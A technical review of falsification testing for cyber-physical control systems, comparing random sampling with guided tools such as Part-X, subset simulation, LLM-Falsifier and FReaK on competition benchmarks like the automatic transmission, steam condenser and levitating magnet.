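The competition gives no bound on p for the steam condenser with a recurrent-network controller, even though no guided tool that reported a result on it in the 2026 free format found a failure. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The 2026 table has no random result for this requirement, and in the 2025 report Khandait and colleagues state that nobody assessed random sampling on the condenser in the free format.

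*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) includes a random baseline of 50 uniform sampling runs on the condenser. Each run had a 60-second time limit, which allowed about 600 simulations, and none found a failure. The total of about 30,000 simulations gives an upper bound of about 0.0001 on the probability that a randomly sampled simulation fails.

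However, the paper states that the search started from the same seed in all the experiments. This may only mean that the compared methods shared their seeds. But if all 50 runs shared one seed, random sampling tried the same 600 or so inputs 50 times. The bound would then be 3/600, or 0.005, which is 50 times weaker.

The condenser does fail. The same paper combined random sampling with a local search that used linear approximations of the system to choose how to change the input signal. The combination found a failure in all 50 runs, after 87 simulations on average. In the 2025 competition, a tool called FReaK found failures in all ten of its free-format trials, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026, so someone who read only that year's results could easily have concluded that the condenser was safe.

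Even so, p could be exactly zero for the random sampler. The local search can adjust the signal at every moment, so it can produce inputs that the sampler cannot build from its control points. The random result does not distinguish between failures that the sampler almost never hits and failures outside its input space.

### How Part-X estimates the failing volume

Part-X is designed to guide the search and estimate p using the same simulations. It uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models common in Bayesian optimisation. A Gaussian process assumes that nearby inputs have similar robustness, so its predictions become less certain further from the tested inputs.

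The algorithm starts with the whole input space as one box and repeats four steps:

1. Simulate some inputs in each subregion.
2. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each subregion.
3. Classify a subregion as safe if even the low end of the predicted robustness stays above zero throughout, and as failing if even the high end stays below zero.
4. Split the subregions that fit neither description, and continue until the budget runs out.

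Part-X's classifications are provisional, so it reserves some simulations for subregions it has already classified. In the competition, it could run up to 2,000 simulations, including 20 at the start and 20 for each unclassified subregion.

Pedrielli and colleagues use separate models because robustness can jump. If a tiny change in throttle triggers a gear change, robustness on one side of the jump is a poor predictor of robustness on the other. A single Gaussian process would fit a smooth surface across the jump. Separate models only require robustness to be locally continuous, and they can also detect disconnected failing regions.

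The main output is the falsification volume, which is the volume of the failing part of the input space divided by the volume of the whole. Under uniform sampling, this equals p. According to Ernst and colleagues, Part-X calculates it in the competition as the share of the space where a chosen quantile of the predicted robustness is below zero. This calculation uses a model's predictions, while F/T uses observed failures.

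### Comparing Part-X with direct sampling

The competition reports list a 95% interval from Part-X for most requirements but do not analyse these intervals in depth. The next table compares some of them with estimates from the random runs. In the table, "magnet" refers to a system in which a neural network controls a levitating magnet, whose position must settle close to the target each time the target changes.

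| Requirement | Format | Failures / random simulations | Direct estimate of p | Part-X interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | free | 10 / 76 | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| AT6a | free | 10 / 744 | 0.013 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| AT6a | fixed | 10 / 1,566 | 0.006 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| Magnet | free | 10 / 386 | 0.026 | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| Magnet | fixed | 10 / 2,772 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.14 |
| AT52 | fixed | 10 / 741 | 0.013 | 0 to 0 |
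| CCx | free | 7 / 6,870 | 0.001 | 0 to 0 |

The two methods agree on AT2. On AT6a in the free format, the lower end of the Part-X interval is nearly nine times the direct estimate. Chance in the random runs does not explain this gap, since their 95% interval is about 0.006 to 0.023. If 12% of the space failed, as the lower end of the Part-X interval implies, ten trials would take about 85 simulations in total, but they took 744.

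AT2 is one of the few requirements for which the two methods agree. In the free format, 16 requirements have both a Part-X interval and at least one random failure. The direct estimate falls inside the interval for three of them, below it for ten and above it for three. Chance could explain a few of the misses, but most are too large.

Different parameterisations are an obvious possible explanation, since the competition reports do not give the settings of the random runs. The gap on AT6a persists in the fixed format, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

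Part-X's own search is better evidence. On AT6a in the free format, it took a median of about 51 simulations to find its first failure. If at least 12% of its input space failed, even uniform draws would go 51 simulations without a failure less than 1% of the time. On the magnet, the interval implies that about half the space or more fails, so uniform draws would typically find a failure in one or two simulations, but Part-X took a median of 16. Part-X presumably searched the same space whose failing volume it estimated, so a difference in parameterisation from the random runs cannot explain these results. The volume estimates are probably too high.

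Mixed units may explain part of the error on AT6a, whose speed limit applies only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. If the engine reaches 4,000, the robustness is at least 1,000, whatever the speed, while a failing run might have a robustness of −2. A model fitted to values in the thousands can be wrong by far more than 2, so a low quantile of its prediction may drop below zero in many places where the system passes. AT6b and AT6c have the same structure, and their Part-X intervals are also too high. However, the interval for the magnet is too high as well, and its requirement involves only positions, so mixed units cannot explain all of the error.

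Underestimates of the failure rate are more worrying for safety. For AT52 in the fixed format, both ends of the Part-X interval are zero to the published precision, yet about one random input in 74 fails, and Part-X itself found a failure in all ten of its trials. The requirement concerns gear changes, which happen abruptly, and a smooth model could miss many narrow failing regions between its samples, so a Part-X interval of zero to zero is not evidence of safety.

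These intervals depend on the model being right, so they can be narrow and wrong. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) also fits Gaussian processes and splits the space, but it obtains its intervals by conformal inference, which adjusts their width to the model's errors. If the model is poor because there are few samples, the robustness intervals widen while the confidence level stays the same. Pedrielli and colleagues object that conformal regression gives no point estimates and that the tester has to fix the sampling density in advance.

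A tester can also check a Part-X interval with a small number of new runs. If at least 12% of the space fails, 50 fresh uniform draws will include a failure more than 99% of the time, so one who sees 50 passes can discard the interval.

### Sorting requirements by p and budget

Whether a failure counts as rare depends on how many simulations the tester can run. For a budget of B simulations, a failure probability of p = 3/B per run is a natural dividing line, because random sampling then has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The upper line at 30/B is more arbitrary. Above it, random sampling usually finds a failure within a few percent of the budget, so a guided search can save little.

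| Category | Condition | With B = 1,500 | Example (free format) | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | p above 30/B | p above 0.02 | AT2 | Fix the controller or question the requirement |
| Moderate | p from 3/B to 30/B | 0.002 to 0.02 | AT6a | Use random sampling, or guided search if simulations are slow |
| Rare | p below 3/B, with failures found | p below 0.002 | CCx | Use guided search, and add random runs if p itself matters |
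| Unresolved | no random failures | only a bound | AT1 | Use guided search before drawing any conclusion |

The tester should apply the conditions to the whole interval for p, not just to the estimate. CCx is clearly rare, since its interval ends at 0.0018. The AT6a interval, 0.006 to 0.023, extends slightly into the trivial category. If the distinction mattered, a few more random trials would determine which category AT6a belongs in.

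A requirement can change category when the simulation budget changes. The competition tool ARIsTEO is meant for models that take hours to simulate once, and a team with such a model might have time for only 50 runs. The threshold for rare failures would then be 0.06. AT6a would fall below it, and a random trial of 50 runs would find a failure only about half the time.

A requirement that is trivial to falsify still matters to anyone repairing the controller, but it is a poor benchmark for guided search. Ernst and colleagues removed the wind turbine benchmark from the 2022 competition because all the tools falsified it in most trials, some in very few simulations. They also doubted that its wind inputs made a meaningful test.

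Running more random simulations can move a requirement from unresolved to rare, but each tenfold reduction in the bound on the failure probability p takes ten times as many passes. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million takes about three million passes in a row.

### What near misses add

The estimate of p doesn't use the robustness values, but the tester has usually calculated them anyway and can use them to distinguish between two results with the same failure count.

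Suppose a team tests two controllers for the water tank, whose level must stay below 5 m. Each controller passes 1,000 random runs, so p is at most 0.003 for both. The level never rises above 3 m with the first controller, but with the second it comes within 10 cm of the limit in 40 runs and within 1 cm in one of those. Most engineers would rightly worry about the second controller first, even though the bounds are identical.

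A tester can also count how many runs fall below each of several robustness levels. If 400 runs have a margin under 1 m, 100 under 50 cm and 25 under 25 cm, the count falls by a factor of four each time the margin halves, and failures may be very rare or absent. If the counts are 400, 300 and 250, the count falls much more slowly, and failures are probably close by. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that runs near the limit behave like those slightly further away. A controller that suddenly switches to a bad mode may give no warning.

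In the condenser experiment, the highest possible robustness is 0.25, when the pressure stays exactly in the middle of its range. A constant steam flow gave about 0.21. The lowest value in each random run averaged 0.084, so random inputs brought the pressure about two-thirds of the way from the middle to a limit. When the local search started from random samples, the failures it found averaged −0.0018, which breaks the requirement by less than a hundredth of the width of the permitted range. An engineer might reasonably ask whether the limits of 87 and 87.5 are that exact.

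It also helps to check which part of the requirement produced the robustness value. A large value on AT6a may reflect only the engine speed. On AFC27, if a run lacks the abrupt throttle movement that triggers the requirement, its robustness value comes from the throttle, so even a thousand such passes with high robustness would provide no information about the fuel controller.

### Why p does not measure the difficulty for guided search

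A tester who knows p can predict how long random sampling will take. The Part-X trials in the fixed format show that a smaller p does not necessarily make the problem harder for every other method.

| Requirement | p from random runs | Random: mean simulations | Part-X: trials with a failure | Part-X: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT52 | 0.013 | 74.1 | 10 of 10 | 66.5 |
| AT1 | at most 0.0002 | no failure found | 10 of 10 | 30.5 |
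| CC4 | at most 0.0002 | no failure found | 0 of 10 | no failure found |

Failures of AT1 are at least 60 times rarer than failures of AT52, yet Part-X needed less than half as many simulations to find them. CC4, another requirement on the line of cars, concerns the gap between the last two. It has the same bound on p as AT1, but Part-X always found failures of AT1 and never found any of CC4, although other guided tools have.

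The likely reason is the shape of the robustness function. In AT1, more throttle brings the car steadily closer to the speed limit, so each simulation helps to choose the next one. In AT52, the gearbox is either in second gear or not, so each simulation gives a search much less guidance. Abbas and colleagues recommended uniform random exploration as a measure of difficulty. It shows how much of the input space fails, but one failure set can be much harder for a guided search to find than another of the same size.

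## Why guided search usually finds rare failures with fewer simulations

Unlike random sampling, a guided search chooses new inputs based on how close earlier simulations came to failure. It relies on the assumption that inputs with low robustness are closer to a failure, so it runs the next simulations near those inputs. When the assumption holds, the search can reach a one-in-a-million failure through a few steps that are each fairly likely to succeed.

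### Turning one rare event into six likely ones

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates the idea with coins. The chance of getting 20 heads from 20 coins is about one in a million, so someone who throws all 20 together until they all land heads will need about a million throws. Flipping one coin at a time, and moving to the next only after a head, takes about 40 flips because each head takes two on average.

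Siu-Kui Au and James Beck turned this into a method called subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), where one of their examples is a five-storey building in an earthquake. The method replaces the coins with a series of thresholds. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses thresholds that fall to zero, which fits robustness directly. With five thresholds b₁ > b₂ > … > b₅ above zero,

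p = P(ρ < b₁) · P(ρ < b₂ given ρ < b₁) · … · P(ρ < 0 given ρ < b₅)

If each of the six factors is 0.1, p is one in a million. The tester does not have to choose the thresholds in advance, because the method sets them as it goes:

1. Draw 500 random inputs and simulate them.
2. Keep the 50 with the lowest robustness, and set the threshold halfway between the 50th and 51st lowest values.
3. From each of the 50, make a chain of nine more inputs. At each link, change the control points slightly and simulate the result. If its robustness is below the threshold, move to the new input. Otherwise count the old one again.
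4. Return to step 2 with the resulting 500 inputs, until at least 50 of them fail.

The first level takes 500 simulations. The other five take 450 each, since each reuses 50 inputs, so the total is 2,750. A random search would need a million simulations on average to find its first failure. A tester who only wants one failure can usually stop after about 2,000, because inputs below b₄ already fail about once in a hundred.

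The 2,750 simulations give only a rough estimate of p. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give a formula for the error, which in this case puts the standard error at about 70% of p. Random sampling would still need about two million simulations to do as well. The advantage shrinks quickly as failures become more common:

| p | Random simulations needed to match one simulation in subset simulation |
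|---|---|
| 0.000001 | about 800 |
| 0.0001 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 |

Random sampling is the better way to estimate p when p = 0.01. The inputs in a chain resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an independent draw, and the formula roughly quadruples the number of simulations to account for this. The two methods are equally efficient when p is about 0.006, which is the estimated failure probability of AT6a in the fixed format.

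Beck and Zuev also describe a variant called splitting, which suits control loops because it divides each run at points in time. If a random drive has brought the car close to the speed limit after 12 seconds, splitting keeps those 12 seconds and draws several new continuations. If the simulator can save and restore its state, it computes only the continuations.

Falsification tools rarely use subset simulation, but hill climbing and CMA-ES exploit the same structure. These methods can also find failures faster, because the inputs they try do not have to follow any particular distribution.

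### What the argument assumes

The product formula is true of any system, but the number of simulations stays small only if slight changes to low-robustness inputs lead towards failures. Suppose a controller fails only in a narrow band of inputs and passes comfortably all around it. The first 500 draws will almost certainly miss the band, and step 2 will then discard the draws around it. Every later level will search for lower robustness in a part of the space where nothing fails.

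Guided search also needs robustness to vary between runs. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 in the transmission's gear requirements. If most of the 500 runs tie at 0.5, picking the lowest 50 is close to picking at random.

Finally, the chains must reach every kind of failure for the estimate of p to be right. If all 50 inputs at some level have a high throttle, the method may never find failures that need hard braking, and the estimate will then be too low. A chain also hardly moves if the changes to its inputs are tiny, or so large that it rejects most new inputs. One rule of thumb in Beck and Zuev is to adjust the size of the changes until the chain accepts 30 to 50% of new inputs.

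Random sampling needs none of this. Beck and Zuev note that its accuracy does not depend on the shape of the failure set or the number of dimensions.

### AT1, a failure in a corner

AT1 requires the car's speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues simulate the transmission for 50 seconds. Each input is a list of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, which set the values at evenly spaced times, with smooth curves between them.

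With full throttle at all seven points and no braking, the car reaches 120.2 at second 20, and the robustness is −0.21. With full throttle at only the first three points, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness is +0.42. The third throttle point is at about second 17 and the fourth at second 25. In the passing run, the throttle starts to close about three seconds before the requirement stops applying, which is enough to prevent the failure.

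Six of the ten numbers matter here, namely the first four throttle points and the brake points at seconds 0 and 25. The other four come at second 33 or later, too late to make much difference. Suppose the run fails whenever all six numbers are within 10% of the correct limit. Then a uniform draw causes a failure with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Corner sampling picks all six correct limits with probability 1/2⁶, so it needs about 64 draws on average.

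The 10% tolerance is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed tolerance | Chance that a uniform draw fails | Failures expected in 15,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 64 million | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 0.015 |
| 20% | 1 in 15,625 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 in 1,372 | 11 |

If the 15,000 random runs that passed AT1 in the competition's free format used the same control points, the tolerance is very unlikely to be 30%. Even 10% may be too high, because the full-throttle run fails by only 0.21. The corner sampler needs 64 draws at any tolerance.

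Guided search has an easier task than uniform sampling because the six numbers affect robustness separately. Raising one throttle point makes the car faster even when the other points are only moderate, so guided search can improve the numbers a few at a time, whereas uniform sampling has to get all six right in the same draw.

The published results for AT1 in the free format nevertheless differ greatly between guided tools. In the table, FReaK's result is from the 2025 competition, LLM-Falsifier's is from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, and the rest are from the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues.

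| Method | Trials with a failure | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 of 10 | no failure found |
| ARIsTEO | 0 of 10 | no failure found |
| ATheNA | 0 of 10 | no failure found |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimisation) | 0 of 10 | no failure found |
| ForeSee | 8 of 10 | 472.6 |
| Part-X | 10 of 10 | 34.9 |
| FReaK | 10 of 10 | 4.8 |
| LLM-Falsifier | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

After its 20 starting simulations, Part-X needed about 15 more on average to find a failure. Three other guided tools did no better than random sampling, so guiding the search does not guarantee an improvement.

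ConBO-LS had to divide its 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission requirements, which may partly account for its result. ATheNA's result is more surprising, because its developers had designed 60% of its objective to reward a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and light braking in the first 25. Those rewards may have stopped too early. In the format above, an input with full throttle for 17 seconds and none afterwards fully satisfies that part of the objective and still passes. ATheNA also uses simulated annealing, which may rarely push several numbers to their limits at once. Khandait and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

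FReaK fits a linear model of the system and calculates which input should give the lowest robustness. The solution to a linear problem like this often lies at a corner of the feasible region, which may be why FReaK is so quick on AT1.

### What language models add

LLM-Falsifier, a tool built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a language model to search for failures. The prompt contains the requirement, the name and range of each control point, and the results of up to ten earlier simulations. The model outputs one new input, and the tool simulates it and adds the result to the next prompt. Each result includes the robustness, some output values, and the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness. For the near miss on AT1, the critical time is second 20.

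To find out which information helps, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added it in stages, using the small model GPT-5-nano. Each cell in the next table gives the number of successful trials out of ten and the mean number of simulations in those trials. CC5 is a requirement on the gaps between the cars in the line of five.

| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6a | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges and robustness only | 9, mean 25.2 | 7, mean 42.6 | 10, mean 12.0 |
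| Requirement and signal names added | 10, mean 1.4 | 9, mean 33.9 | 5, mean 59.0 |
| Output values added | 10, mean 1.4 | 10, mean 15.3 | 4, mean 49.5 |
| Critical time added | 10, mean 1.2 | 10, mean 9.7 | 7, mean 29.0 |

On AT1, most of the language model's advantage comes from the input names. A language model that is told which numbers are throttle and which are brake can use what it learned about cars in training, while a numerical optimiser has to discover from simulations that more throttle means more speed. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tried an open model, which wrote that it needed "high throttle and low brake", and its first input made the system fail.

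The names alone are not enough for AT6a, because it is hard to guess how much throttle makes the car fast enough without pushing the engine past 3,000 revolutions per minute. The output values and the critical time help a lot here. On CC5, the names made the search worse, perhaps because they suggested a plausible strategy that doesn't work.

For the main comparison, the team used the larger GPT-5-mini and limited each trial to 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 in the competition. LLM-Falsifier was the best tool on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. On six of them, it found a failure at the first simulation in all ten trials.

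Those six are less impressive than they sound. On three of them (AT2, CC1 and CC2), random sampling also found a failure in every trial, after 8 to 15 simulations on average. A fourth, NNx, is a requirement on the levitating magnet that random sampling never violated in ten trials. But GPT-5-nano also violated NNx at the first simulation in every trial when its prompt gave only the ranges, without names or the requirement, so knowledge of magnets can't explain the result. Perhaps the model's default first guess is a very regular signal, which independent draws almost never produce.

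An optimiser that starts at a well-chosen corner has some information built in, which is how Hybrid-Corner-Random could succeed at its first simulation on the line of cars. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore overstate the case a little when they argue that a purely numerical optimiser could hardly succeed at its first simulation, because it has no information yet.

CCx is better evidence that language models can guide the search. Failures are rare under random sampling, with a p of about 0.001, yet LLM-Falsifier found one in every trial, after an average of nine simulations compared with 110.5 for FReaK. GPT-5-nano succeeded in only one of ten trials, so the model's capability matters here, and models newer than GPT-5-mini may do better.

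Another team's result on AT1 supports the same conclusion. Their tool, GLLMPro, uses GPT-5 and falsified AT1 at the first simulation in all ten trials of the competition's fixed format. However, the benchmarks have been public for years, so either model may have seen them in training.

LLM-Falsifier's weakest results are on some of the systems with neural-network controllers. On the magnet's main requirement, it found a failure in one trial out of ten, while random sampling did so in all ten, after 38.6 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier also found no failure of the steam condenser, or of a version of the magnet requirement with a wider tolerance. The magnet's only input is a reference position, so a model can infer little from its name. A team testing a learned controller therefore cannot assume that the AT1 result will carry over.

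### Learned agents with only pass or fail

Some tests have no useful robustness value. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two agents trained by reinforcement learning and recorded only whether each run, or episode, ended in a catastrophe. One agent had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the other had to drive a simulated car without hitting the walls.

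The typical humanoid agent, trained for 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A team could easily run a large number of random episodes, see no falls, and wrongly conclude that the agent never falls.

Uesato and colleagues got their intermediate steps from the agent's own history. Early in training, the agent falls much more often, and often for related reasons. They trained a network on those early episodes to predict the chance of failure from the starting position. The search then draws many random starting positions, picks the one with the highest predicted chance, and runs the final agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails. The median results over five agents in each domain were:

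| Agent | Random: expected episodes to a failure | Guided: expected episodes to a failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

They also used the predictor to estimate p. The method runs risky starting positions more often than they would naturally occur and reduces the weight of each failure to compensate. If it runs a position 50 times as often as normal, a failure from there counts as a fiftieth of a failure. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as every position that can fail keeps some chance of selection.

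Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. They also tried replaying the starting positions that had caused falls in training, most recent first. This took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a fall on the humanoid, so most of the old starting positions no longer caused falls.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. As Corso and colleagues describe it, a search method chooses a disturbance at each time step, such as a movement by another vehicle, and adds the logarithm of its probability to the run's score. A run that ends without a failure gets a penalty. The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the highest-scoring failing run is also the most probable one.

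A fixed penalty gives a near miss the same score as a safe run, so it can't guide the search toward a failure. For collisions, testers commonly measure the smallest distance between the two vehicles, which serves the same purpose as robustness in other tests. The method also needs a realistic probability model of the disturbances, while ordinary falsification needs only their ranges.

*DreamTest* (2026) guides its search with a model trained to predict how an episode will unfold. It also identifies two ways in which earlier comparisons of guided tests for learned agents can mislead. A failure recorded during training may come from an old version of the agent, and a search that starts from recorded failures may just find them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns the recorded cases with the final agent and counts only new failures. Under these stricter rules, its best combinations still found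 more failures on average than the competing methods across three benchmarks.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses knowledge of where failures tend to occur. By default, its method first tries inputs near the boundary of the allowed space, but a tester can direct it to other regions. It was consistently among the fastest to find a first failure in a comparison with four existing methods, including search-based ones. This is consistent with AT1, where a good guess about the boundary helps more than a lot of feedback from simulations.

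### When fewer simulations take longer

The comparisons so far count simulations, as the competition does. Its participants run their tools on different machines, so the tools' running times are not comparable. But a team with a deadline cares about time, and a guided method takes time to choose each input.

In 2014 Marcel Böhme and Soumya Paul analysed this trade-off for software testing. They showed that if a systematic test takes long enough compared with a random one, random testing is more efficient on average, even though each systematic test is better chosen. A simple version of the argument works for control loops. Let s be the time for one simulation, c the extra time a guided method needs to choose an input, and g the number of simulations it needs on average. Guided search takes g · (s + c), and random sampling takes s/p. Guided search is faster when

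s > g · c / (1/p − g)

The tools differ greatly in c. Simulation accounted for 71% of Part-X's running time on AT1 in the free format, so one of its simulations cost about 1.4 times as much as a random one. That hardly matters when random sampling needs thousands. LLM-Falsifier is at the other extreme. With GPT-5-mini, one round of proposing and simulating an input took 81.8 seconds on average on the transmission. If nearly all of that time went to the language model, guided search is faster only when a simulation takes longer than this:

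| Requirement | Random: mean simulations | LLM-Falsifier: mean simulations | Simulation time at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 12 seconds |
| AT6a | 74.4 | 3.3 | 4 seconds |
| AT1 | at least 5,000 | 1.0 | at most 0.02 seconds |

The figure of 5,000 for AT1 comes from the upper bound of 0.0002 on p. On AT2, random sampling with a one-second simulator would typically find a failure in under ten seconds, before the language model finished its first proposal. With the faster GPT-5-nano, which takes 10.9 seconds a round, the break-even simulation time for AT2 drops to under two seconds. On AT1, failures are so rare that even the slower model finds one sooner than random sampling with almost any simulator.

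Slow simulations favour guided search for the same reason. If one simulation takes an hour, the 82 seconds add about 2%. At the average rates above, finding a failure of AT6a would then take a little over three hours with LLM-Falsifier and about three days with random sampling on a single machine.

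## How random sampling has fared against guided tools on benchmarks

The 2026 competition report by Khandait and colleagues provides the broadest direct comparison available between uniform random sampling and guided tools. In the fixed format, random sampling found a failure in all ten trials for 15 of 22 requirements, in some trials for three, and in none for four. In the free format, it found a failure in every trial for 12 of 18 requirements, in some trials for four, and in none for two, AT1 and CC4.

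The free-format table has no random-sampling results for four more requirements: NNx, the magnet requirement with a wider tolerance, the steam condenser, and a collision-avoidance system for an F-16. The zeros next to the empty cells for the first three are easy to mistake for random results, but they belong to ARIsTEO and ATheNA. In the 2025 report, Khandait and colleagues confirm that nobody ran random sampling on these four requirements, so how often it violates NNx in the free format is unknown.

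### Wins, losses and ties

The next table compares random sampling with each guided tool in the fixed format, using every requirement for which both have a result. The last column covers only the requirements on which both succeeded in all ten trials.

| Guided tool | Random has the higher falsification rate | Same rate | Random has the lower rate | Both always succeed: random needs fewer simulations |
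|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | 3 | 15 | 4 | 3 of 12 |
| ATheNA | 2 | 16 | 4 | 9 of 14 |
| CRLFal | 0 | 13 | 3 | 3 of 13 |
| FlexiFal | 0 | 13 | 3 | 11 of 13 |
| ForeSee | 4 | 13 | 5 | 4 of 13 |
| GLLMPro | 3 | 12 | 3 | 4 of 12 |
| ConBO-LS | 2 | 14 | 6 | 5 of 13 |
| All | 14 | 96 | 28 | 39 of 90 |

Ties between random sampling and guided search are by far the most common result, though random sampling loses twice as often as it wins. In 90 of the 96 ties, both methods always found a failure. The number of simulations they needed was within a factor of three in 57 of those 90 comparisons. Guided search needed less than a third as many as random sampling in 19, and random sampling needed less than a third as many as guided search in 14.

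Random sampling looks better in the free format. Excluding CRLFal and FlexiFal, whose free-format entries are copies of their fixed-format results, random sampling has a higher success rate than the guided tool in 17 comparisons, the same rate in 50 and a lower rate in 16. Where both methods always succeed, random sampling needs fewer simulations in 35 of 45 comparisons.

Some of this advantage is an artefact. ForeSee used piecewise-constant signals throughout, and its results on the transmission and the line of cars are identical in both tables. On AT52, random sampling needed 4.1 simulations in the free format, against 51.2 for ForeSee, but it needed 74.1 with piecewise-constant signals, so the gap comes from the signals. The comparison with ARIsTEO is also unreliable here. On both AT6c and AT6abc, which combines AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, ARIsTEO went from ten free-format successes out of ten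 in 2025 to none in 2026. The drop is far too large to be due to chance, and the report doesn't explain it.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, because the tools were entered for different requirements and some needed tuning for each one. Still, two tools clearly did better than random sampling. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent that builds the input piece by piece. After each piece, a monitor measures how much the system's current behaviour contributes to breaking the requirement. The agent receives that measurement as its reward, so it gets feedback on each piece before the run ends.

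With a budget of 100 simulations per trial, CRLFal never had a lower falsification rate than random sampling with 1,500. On AT6b and CCx it succeeded in every trial, whereas random sampling with 100 simulations would succeed in about 19% of trials on AT6b and 7% on CCx. However, CRLFal was tested only on the transmission and the cars, neither of which has a learned controller.

The other is FReaK, which competed in 2025 but not in 2026. It found a failure in every trial on all 21 free-format requirements it entered. Random sampling also falsified 12 of these in every trial, and FReaK needed fewer simulations on 11 of those 12. Four of the 21 requirements are for systems with neural-network controllers. On the magnet's main requirement, FReaK needed two simulations on average, compared with 38.6 for random sampling.

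Random sampling often matches or beats a particular guided tool, but it rarely beats the best one. A team that picks a guided tool without testing it against random sampling may well end up with one that performs worse than random sampling.

### Easy requirements and start-up samples

Many ties arise because the tool falsifies the requirement before its guided search begins. ConBO-LS samples 100 inputs before its optimiser chooses any. In the fixed format, it always falsified 17 requirements. On 11 of them its mean was below 100 simulations, so most of the falsifications on those 11 came from the initial samples. For these requirements, the table mostly compares two ways of sampling without feedback.

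FlexiFal simulates a set of inputs before it starts searching for failures, and this can take more simulations than an easy requirement needs. It uses the set to fit a decision tree that predicts robustness, then looks for failures where the tree predicts them. Its developers chose the size of the set by trial and error, trying to keep it small. But on AT53, which requires the gearbox to stay in third gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, FlexiFal took 75 simulations and random sampling took 1.5. The initial set accounts for many of the cases where random sampling needed fewer simulations, including seven of the 14 where FlexiFal needed at least three times as many.

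Neither case shows much about how guidance performs when failures are rare, and CCx is a better test of that. Random sampling falsified it in six of ten fixed-format trials, while ForeSee, ConBO-LS, CRLFal and FlexiFal did so in all ten. Not every guided tool beat random sampling, however, as ATheNA falsified it in only three.

### AFC27: a decisive win, but for which tool?

AFC27, the fuel-controller requirement that applies after abrupt throttle moves, seems to be the clearest example of guided tools outperforming random sampling. Random sampling found no violations in ten trials, while every guided tool with a result reported violations.

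| Method | Trials with a reported failure | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 of 10 | no failure found |
| GLLMPro | 10 of 10 | 1.3 |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10 | 2.5 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 of 10 | 5.9 |
| FlexiFal | 10 of 10 | 32.6 |
| Part-X | 10 of 10, none confirmed | 34.3 |
| ConBO-LS | 10 of 10 | 101.8 |
| ATheNA | 9 of 10 | 242.2 |

ForeSee's 2.5 simulations are too few to credit to feedback, because it uses CMA-ES, which has to simulate a batch of inputs before it can adjust its search. A batch normally contains more than two or three inputs.

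A short calculation suggests instead that the zero for random sampling comes from a mistake in the setup. In the fixed format, the throttle takes ten values between 0 and 61.2 degrees. The requirement applies when the throttle jumps from below 8.8 to above 40, or back, and seven of the nine changes between values come late enough to count. With independent uniform values, about 47% of signals contain at least one jump that counts. If most of those runs fail, random draws alone would find a failure in two or three simulations, as ForeSee did.

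However, ConBO-LS found its first failure at simulation 101 in the median trial, so its 100 start-up samples typically all passed. That would almost never happen if 47% of inputs failed. Part-X took a median of 27 simulations to find a failure, so its 20 starting inputs also usually passed. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that most of the input space fails.

The tools probably ran AFC27 with at least two different setups. Failures seem to be common in ForeSee's setup and rare in the one shared by ConBO-LS and Part-X, which both belong to Ψ-TaLiRo. If the random runs came from Ψ-TaLiRo's own sampler, ConBO-LS is the fair comparison. In that case, guidance was decisive, because all 15,000 random inputs passed, while ConBO-LS usually needed only one or two guided simulations after its start-up phase to find a failure. ForeSee's faster result is weaker evidence for guidance, since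 random sampling might have done equally well in its setup.

The results on AFC33, the fuel controller's power-mode requirement, raise the same suspicion. ForeSee found a failure on the first simulation in all ten trials, before it had any results to learn from. Random sampling, ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ConBO-LS and Part-X never found one.

### AT6b: when robustness points the wrong way

AT6b limits the car's speed to 50 for the first eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. Random sampling falsified it in every fixed-format trial, which four guided tools failed to do.

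| Method | Trials with a failure | Mean simulations in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| CRLFal | 10 of 10 | 53.3 |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10 | 252.4 |
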